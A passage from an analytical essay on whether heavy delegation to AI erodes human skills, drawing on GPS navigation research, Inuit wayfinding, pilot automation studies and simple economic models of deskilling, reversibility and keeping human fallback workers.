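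In an experiment using films of Soho, people who had been trained in the area either navigated for themselves or followed instructions. Activity in part of the hippocampus, a region that spatial memory depends on, tracked the change in the number of onward streets each time they entered a new street, but only when they navigated for themselves. People without the training couldn't detect these changes from the films, so the activity probably came from remembering the streets. Following directions seems to save people that effort but also give them less practice. The experiment only measured activity during the films, so it can't show whether anyone navigates worse afterwards. The brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot have the same limitation.

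### Does the ability itself decline?

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks, without GPS. Those who had used GPS for more hours in their lives noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26) and drew poorer maps of the maze (r = −0.22). Both relationships are weak, with GPS use accounting for only about 5% of the variation in map scores. Of the 33 correlations the paper reports between GPS habits and performance, nine were significant, and all nine linked heavier use or reliance to worse navigation.

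The 13 drivers who returned provide the main evidence of change over time. The more they had used GPS since the first test, the more their map scores had worsened relative to other people's (r = −0.52), with a similar result in part of the other maze task (r = −0.68). The interval around the second figure runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or close to zero. The same correlations would appear if the heaviest users had improved less than others on tasks they had all done before. The follow-up was also unplanned, so the researchers could test only people they could still reach.

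Poor navigation may also lead people to use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because drivers who had used GPS for longer did not rate their sense of direction lower (r = 0.07). But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They had no significant relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes in the test. Someone who has been lost a few times may well start using GPS without concluding that she has a poor sense of direction.

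The same check is almost useless for the returning drivers. The correlation between their GPS use and the change in their self-ratings had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with nearly any relationship. Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably caused the decline, but they warn against strong conclusions and ask for a larger study.

Only one other study in the review followed people over time. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, had 17 people use GPS in smart glasses for about three months, while a control group of 16 walked without GPS. The GPS users did not become worse at navigating a virtual city. Connections between the hippocampus and some other brain areas weakened in the GPS group and strengthened in the control group, but this result was exploratory, with 16 such changes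 in 123 tests where chance alone would produce about six. The researchers did not assign people at random, because those who already wore spectacles went into the control group. The GPS users had the navigation app on for only 33 hours on average, which may be too little to weaken a skill they had practised since childhood.

The largest direct test found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance (p = 0.35). In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance* (2024), Yavuz, He and colleagues had just over 800 American adults steer a boat through a phone game that predicts how well people find their way in real places, and measured reliance on GPS with most of Dahmani and Bohbot's questions. In Dolan's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (2024), Yavuz reasons that if GPS were harmful, the people who use it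 most should be worse navigators. That would follow only if heavy and light users were otherwise alike. The game also shows players a map before they set off, so it tests whether they can use a map more than whether they learn a place by moving through it. GPS could weaken that kind of learning without affecting map use.

In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) found that, among 249 people, those who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at navigating. Feeling dependent on GPS is different from using it often, though, and people who have always got lost easily have good reason to feel dependent on it.

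Miola and colleagues combined the results of 18 studies:

| What researchers measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The last row is weak evidence about unaided performance, because most of those experiments measured wayfinding while people were using GPS. The first row combines two kinds of study with different results. Six experiments compared GPS with another aid or no aid. GPS users learned less in two, learned more on at least one measure in two, and did about equally well in two. In all five studies that compared people by how much they used GPS, heavier users knew less. One would expect this pattern if the correlation arises partly because poor navigators choose GPS. The reviewers rated 69% of the studies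 as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

Age may also matter, because people who learned to find their way before GPS could lose the skill, while younger people might never acquire it. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) reports that healthy older drivers who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did not navigate measurably worse. One explanation it offers is that they had formed their abilities before GPS became common. *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages and found results consistent with the worry that younger people develop the skill less. Those results were self-ratings, and young people may also be less confident because they have driven less.

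There is fair evidence that people who follow directions often learn less about the route. Years of following directions could plausibly weaken wayfinding ability in general, but data from 13 drivers can't establish this.

### A total that few drivers seem to regret

Most drivers never got to choose the overall result, since nobody asked them twenty years ago whether they wanted to stop learning routes. It is much less clear that they would have refused, or that they regret it now. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students about the app Maps, only 5% wanted a world without it. The students may not have known how well they could find their way without the app, so their answers don't quite amount to endorsement. But knowing might not change many answers, because most drivers lose very little.

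Suppose GPS fails a driver on one trip in 500, and each failure delays her 15 minutes longer than it would delay someone who knows the roads. Her lack of skill then adds an average of 1.8 seconds to each trip. If GPS saves her even a minute on a typical trip, she would be right to use it every time.

The model of the analyst's payoffs leads to the same conclusion. The value of the tasks she delegated depended on her own skill, but GPS helps a driver with no sense of direction almost as much as a driver with a good one. The value of delegating (A) therefore stays nearly constant while the value of finding the way without GPS (H) falls. A driver who ignores the effect on H and one who counts it in full will both delegate almost everything, so neither is on a primrose path.

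GPS may also help people get around more. The study of older drivers links GPS use to greater driving mobility, although people who drive to more places also have more use for GPS.

### Inuit hunters

Losing the skill can have far worse consequences in the Arctic. Hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian territory of Nunavut, traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrifts, tides, currents, stars and the behaviour of animals, a skill that takes years to learn from experienced people. *Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005) describes a concern that arose there in the mid-1990s that younger hunters were relying too heavily on electronic navigation and motor vehicles.

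A GPS receiver can show the direct line to a camp, but Dahmani and Bohbot note that this is rarely the best route in such places because it does not account for safety. UN Atlas of the Oceans' *All Can Be Lost* (2013) mentions hunters who follow a plotted route onto thin ice, and says that reports of serious accidents spread as the devices did. Aporta (2005) writes that rescuers in Nunavut go out every year for people who are lost, have broken down or have fallen through ice, and that relatively young travellers are increasingly involved.

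These accounts make the danger credible but don't establish how much of it GPS causes. Engines can also fail far from home, and young people may have spent less time on the land for other reasons. Accident reports also can't show how many hunters GPS has brought home safely.

The driver's receiver would be much more dangerous to rely on here. Suppose it again fails on one trip in 500, and one failure in 20 kills a hunter who can't find his own way. Over 2,000 trips, his risk of dying this way is about 18%. He would have little warning, since he has an 82% chance of making his first 100 trips without a failure. These figures are invented, but they show why a long run of good trips is poor evidence that he can do without the skill.

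Older people in Igloolik could object to the combined result of these choices even if the younger hunters who made them are content. The community may need wayfinding skills even if a particular hunter doesn't, because people who never learned them can't teach them. As with junior posts in firms, each young hunter's choice has little effect on how many teachers there will be.

Aporta and Higgs also see a loss unrelated to accidents. Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* quotes them calling the GPS traveller's remaining connection with the surroundings "shallow". A hunter who values reading the land for its own sake could regret losing that ability even if his receiver never failed. Some drivers may feel the same about no longer knowing their way around their city.

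### From one skill to many

How people use GPS seems to matter, as with AI. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task, although they also reported depending on it more. They resemble the people in the fraction trials who asked the chatbot for hints instead of answers. In both cases people chose how to use the tool, so those who were already keener to learn may have chosen differently.

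Research on GPS also shows how easily researchers can fail to collect evidence on lasting effects. Only two of the 23 studies in the review followed anyone over time. To learn what ten years of delegating to AI does to people, researchers would need to test them before they start and plan the later tests from the beginning.

However, most drivers' contentment with GPS is a poor guide to AI, partly because GPS is so easy to check. A driver finds out within the hour whether she has reached the right address, and she needs no wayfinding skill to tell. The analyst's report can omit a loss for months, and she can notice the omission only if she knows the figures, which she stops learning when she delegates. She is more like the hunter, who must read the ice to see that his route is dangerous.

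The driver also still decides where to go. An analyst who lets AI choose what to report is like a driver who lets GPS choose the destination.

Wayfinding is also one narrow skill, and a driver who loses it can still do her job and manage her money. AI can take over drafting, checking and deciding together, and these skills support one another. The analyst learned the figures by drafting, which made her better at checking them, and checking them helped her decide which ones mattered. Estimating the loss of each skill separately and adding the results would therefore understate the total loss.

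Some of her tasks are still much like following GPS. If AI converts a table from one format to another, she can see at a glance whether it worked, and she loses little if she forgets how to do it herself. She can reasonably hand over that task as drivers hand over navigation, but their experience is a much weaker argument for letting AI decide what the board sees.

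## Telling a trap from beneficial specialization

It is often worth losing a skill to gain something better. Most people in rich countries can't bake their own bread or mend their own shoes, and they live better because they leave both to others. High delegation to AI could work the same way. It counts as *beneficial specialization* if it leaves the person better off overall, even though some of their skills decline.

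### The case for delegating nearly everything

Economists defend specialization with the idea of *comparative advantage*. Each worker should do the tasks for which they give up the least other output, even if somebody else is better at all of them.

Suppose the analyst's company pays for a fixed amount of AI use each day, enough for the system to prepare 60 tables or review 4 sites. In a day, she can prepare 10 tables or review 2 sites, so the system can do more of either task. But each site review means 15 fewer tables from the system and only 5 fewer from her. If the company needs 60 tables a day, the system should make them all while she reviews 2 sites. If she made tables instead, she would make 10, the system would make 50, and the remaining AI use would cover only two thirds of a review.

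The argument depends on the system's time being scarce. If a second copy costs almost nothing, it can do the reviews too. The argument also assumes that skills are fixed, but preparing the tables may keep the analyst good at reviews.

Past cases of delegating mental work are somewhat reassuring. Plato condemned writing because he thought people would stop using their memories, yet few people today think literacy has made us less intelligent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' skills in calculation and problem solving. But a calculator does only one step of a problem. A pupil who wants the price of 12 discounted tickets still has to decide what to multiply, whereas a chatbot can answer the whole question. The paper also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence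 in AI reported less critical thinking, and it leaves open whether generative AI breaks with the older pattern.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) give a more radical defence in *The extended mind*. They argue that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind if they play an active role in the person's thinking. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook. He always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down only what he accepted at the time. Gertler summarizes the argument with another example, a calculator that someone keeps clipped to her and uses constantly.

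If this is right, testing the analyst without her AI system is a little like testing Otto without his notebook. Her unaided performance has fallen, but the relevant measure is how well she thinks with the system.

The notes the analyst has stored in the system closely resemble Otto's notebook, but the system's choice of what to report does not, because she never accepted that choice before the system made it. Otto can safely trust his notebook without checking it because he wrote it himself. If the analyst trusts her system just as automatically, it could mislead her. *Doom Researching* (2026) makes a related distinction between using AI to retrieve a reference, which leaves the judgement to the researcher, and using it to decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

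Even if the system is part of her mind, she and the system together could still produce worse reports than she used to write alone. The extended-mind view is a good reason to measure the person and the tool together, but we can't use it to predict the result.

### Changing one number

In the invented example of a primrose path, a delegated task was worth A(d) = 14 − 8d and a task the analyst did herself was worth H(d) = 8 − 3d. Now suppose delegated work loses much less value as she delegates more, so that A(d) = 14 − 2d, while H stays the same. Her average payoff becomes

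V(d) = d(14 − 2d) + (1 − d)(8 − 3d) = 8 + 3d + d²

This rises throughout, from 8 with no delegation to 12 with full delegation. Both options still lose value, A from 14 to 12 and H from 8 to 5, and each handover still reduces her later payoffs. But the harm is always smaller than the immediate gain, so a maximizer who counts all of that harm also delegates everything.

The table shows what happens for other rates of decline in A.

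| Fall in A between no delegation and full delegation | Best delegation level | Average at the best level | Average at full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 9.1 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 8.75 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 8.45 | 6 |

If A falls by 4.5 or less, full delegation is best. If A falls by between 4.5 and 6, she delegates too much but still ends up better off than when she began. She is on a primrose path only if A falls by more than 6.

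In every row, her own work declines from 8 to 5 and a meliorator delegates everything. Someone who knew only her delegation level and unaided performance could not tell the rows apart, so neither a lost skill nor rising delegation is enough to show that she is in a trap.

A loss of skill doesn't by itself show that delegation is a trap. Aouad and colleagues prove that AI help shifts the workforce towards lower skill in their model, but productivity falls only under further conditions, one of which is that the loss from deskilling outweighs the gain from AI. Early output figures don't settle the question either, because in Caosun and Aral's model output rises at first even in cases where it later falls.

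### References and job candidates

The analyst needs other evidence, and what she finds will differ between tasks such as formatting the references in a report and judging candidates for a job on her team.

The most important thing to find out is whether delegated work gets worse as the person's own skill declines. An employer could give the same AI system to people who have kept practising a task and to people who have stopped, then compare the finished work. For reference formatting, the two groups would probably do equally well, since anyone can hold the result against a style guide. (Checking that the sources exist is a separate task, and one worth keeping an eye on.)

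Judging candidates scores badly on several of the features Tomašev and colleagues use to describe tasks. It requires a lot of context about the team, and success is partly a matter of preference. It is also hard to verify, because she learns only after months whether a hire is good and never learns how the candidates she rejected would have done. To notice that the system has overlooked someone promising, she may need the judgement she would have kept by interviewing people.

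Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that such judgement comes from character, trained intuition and experience, and that nobody can reduce it to rules. They mostly discuss soldiers but think their argument applies more widely. If they are right, a checklist would not replace the interviews she no longer conducts. They do not measure how well people judge, though, and an interviewer who was never better than chance has little skill to lose. They also describe judgement as a finite resource, which is a reason to delegate the references and save her attention for the candidates.

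She should also ask what happens when the AI fails or disappears. Suppose that in the modified example a delegated task is worth 12 when the system works and 5 when it doesn't and she has to do the task herself. If the system fails on one task in ten, her average is 11.3. Full delegation remains better than never delegating until the system fails on 57% of her tasks.

So ordinary breakdowns are a weak argument against delegation, unless the tasks that fail matter much more than the rest. A late reference list is a nuisance, but if the hiring system is down for a fortnight and nobody can assess the applicants, the best of them may take other jobs. The calculation also covers only failures she notices. If the system ranks candidates badly and she can't tell, she doesn't step in.

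### What it costs to go back

If delegation turns out badly, the damage depends on how quickly people can relearn the skills they have lost. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people work either with AI, for a payoff b, or without it, for a payoff equal to their skill. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. From time to time, each person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and tends to copy the peer's choice if the peer's payoff is higher.

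A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, meaning that AI beats expert work. Going back is much harder because the first people to return start with almost no skill, earn little, and attract imitators only if they hold out long enough to relearn. With Lambiotte's standard settings, the population returns only if b falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The speed at which they lost the skill doesn't affect either threshold.

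Between the thresholds, people can get stuck. At b = 0.6, a population that relies on AI keeps relying on it, although everyone could eventually earn 1 without it. A period of low prices could trap them this way. When Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, about 16 weeks was enough to keep people on AI afterwards if they reconsidered their choice about once a week. A shorter period was enough when people lost skills faster.

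Under the same equations, a person who went back alone at b = 0.6, with skills that adapt over about five weeks, would earn less than her colleagues for four and a half weeks and would have made up the loss after about eleven. A patient person might accept that, but someone who copies whoever is doing better this week would give up in the first month. If relearning were ten times slower, breaking even would take more than two years.

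Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data, and its main version assumes that AI is equally useful to skilled and unskilled people. Still, the model suggests asking how long a skill takes to relearn before asking how fast it fades. The analyst could relearn a reference style in an afternoon, but to judge candidates well again she might need dozens of interviews and a year or two to see how the people she chose turned out.

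### Who gains from the handover

When the analyst delegates her references to AI and keeps the hour she saves, she gets both the benefit and any downside. In hiring, the downside falls on other people. A manager who lets AI pick the shortlist saves a day on every vacancy, but the team works with whoever is hired for years, and a applicant may be rejected without a human ever reading their application.

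Catrinescu finds a similar split between managers and whole organisations. The manager gets the credit for savings on wages, while the organisation later becomes less able to adapt. Unless the firm keeps up apprenticeships, the savings are worth more than ten times the measurable cost at the manager's own discount rate. The manager still meets the firm's standards for managers, because the firm doesn't record the lost adaptability in its accounts. If the person who approves a handover will have left before the harm appears, their satisfaction is poor evidence that it was a good idea.

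### Endorsement after a spell without AI

The analyst could also stop using AI for a while and then decide whether she wants to return to her old level of delegation. This should make her approval better informed, because she would have recent experience of both ways of working.

The approval a person gives while she is still using the system has known weaknesses. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which tasks felt shorter with AI help because they took less effort. Someone might therefore endorse her level of delegation because she wrongly believes it has saved her hours. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that people's immediate preferences tend to reward a system for making them feel capable, and may be a poor guide to whether it strengthens or weakens them over time.

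Her preferences may also have adapted to her dependence. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has fitted it to what she can get, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An analyst who can no longer judge candidates well may come to regard interviewing as dull administrative work. She could still be right, since people also grow to like a new city for good reasons. But her approval is stronger evidence that the specialization is beneficial if she still approves after finding out what she can no longer do.

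How she feels on the first day without AI is a misleading guide to whether she was in a trap. In the original example, she goes from 6 for a delegated task to 5 for one she does herself, and in the modified example she goes from 12 to 5. She misses the system far more when delegating everything was right, because it was doing more for her. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies the extended-mind view to this kind of disruption. On that view, restricting a system interferes with the thinking of people who regularly reason with it, and whoever imposes the restriction owes them a justification in proportion to the harm.

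After four weeks, the averaging window in the example, her own work is worth 8 again in both cases. She now has reason to avoid full delegation if it gave her 6, and to return to it if it gave her 12. But she has to compare the totals, because delegating the next task is worth 14 in both cases. If she considers only that task, she will start moving toward full delegation again.

The test has practical problems. Nobody knows the averaging window for a real skill, and a month may restore only a little of a skill that took years to build. If her colleagues keep using AI, she will mostly learn what it is like to be slower than they are, so her employer would have to lighten her workload or have the whole team stop using AI.

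A month without AI can also bias her answer the other way, for instance by making her proud of having managed. An employer could check by randomly assigning people to a month with AI or a month without, then asking how much they would choose to delegate. If both groups choose about the same amount, their recent habits probably don't explain the answer. If each group prefers what it has just been doing, its approval is weak evidence, and the employer would have to rely on the quality of the delegated work and how hard it would be to go back.

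### What pilots forget

Aviation regulators already require people to practise skills that machines could exercise for them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes rules that let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers. To fly by instruments, however, they must have done so within the previous six months. The difference goes back to 1971 research in which pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of where they were.

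Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who still fly regularly. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off some of the automatic systems. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the system that shows them how to steer turned off.

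The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to navigate without it, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing. The experimenters also disabled the failure warnings and introduced faults in the instruments. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but when the altimeter was faulty, five did not check the other instruments, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

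Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in training, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), so following the automation closely may preserve some skill, though it is hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

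The study had only 16 volunteers, no earlier test of their skills and no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it can't show how much skill the volunteers had lost. It is still a warning about which skills to practise. If the analyst occasionally types up a table by hand, she may keep her speed at making tables but still forget how to tell when a figure is wrong.

### Small amounts of unaided work

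Regular unaided work can show her whether a skill is fading and also slow the decline. Institutions can arrange this by setting aside AI-free settings, requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before giving someone access, or having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026, *Managing the Human Fallback*). Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI on it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) likewise suggests that support may be especially effective early in a task, when people set goals and break the work into parts.

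In the two invented examples, the analyst risks little by doing a small share of her work unaided. If she keeps five tasks in every hundred for herself, her average falls from 12 to 11.75, or by 2%, in the modified example and rises from 6 to 6.34 in the original. She can therefore start before she knows which example is closer to her own situation.

Lambiotte's model suggests the same. If people ignore their peers' earnings and choose at random 2% of the times they reconsider, the range of b in which they can get stuck shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. Lambiotte mentions that such random switches can happen when a tool is temporarily unavailable, so an occasional unplanned day without AI might help.

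These percentages understate the burden of real unaided tests, because someone out of practice makes mistakes that affect other people. The analyst could avoid some of this harm by ranking a random tenth of the applicants before seeing the system's ranking, and discussing any large disagreement with a colleague. For a vacancy with 200 applicants, ranking 20 of them at 15 minutes each would take her five hours. She could practice mostly on old applications instead, but she would learn the outcome only for people the company had hired.

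### Keeping workers as a fallback

A firm can also keep people involved so that they can take over when AI fails. In Singh and colleagues' model, the AI completes a share α of its work correctly when it functions and fails completely with probability π. The firm chooses a level of engagement, h, between 0 and 1, which is how much of the work it routes through a worker who is less good than the AI. Engagement makes the results worse today but builds the worker's skill. She keeps her skill if

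h = γ/(φπ + γ)

where γ is how fast skill erodes without engagement and φ is how fast she learns from it. With the values that Singh and colleagues use in their illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the firm needs an engagement of 63% if the AI fails 35% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. As AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs the worker less often, but she also gets less practice, so it takes more engagement to keep her ready.

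Whether keeping the worker's skill intact is worthwhile depends on the work. Suppose the AI gets 90% of cases right, the worker alone gets 60% right, and at full engagement the result is halfway between. If the AI fails 5% of the time, keeping her skill intact lowers the share of correct cases by about 13 percentage points through weaker results on ordinary days, and adds back at most 3 points through better results when the AI fails. The firm should keep her skill intact only if a case during a failure matters more than four times as much as an ordinary one, which is plausible for an aircraft or a hospital but not for reference formatting. If her involvement changed the results only a tenth as much, perhaps because she mostly agreed with the AI after working through a case herself, the loss would fall to about 1.3 points, and keeping her skill could be worthwhile even for ordinary work.

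Firms may also invest too little in a fallback because, as with junior posts, trained workers can leave. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, one of two identical firms engages its workers fully and builds their skill, while the other leaves the work to AI and later hires some of the workers its rival trained. The second firm earns 7.73 per worker and the first 7.47. The opposite can happen in the model if workers care enough about learning, because firms then compete to offer jobs that build skill. The model covers only two periods, and the researchers have not tested it against data.
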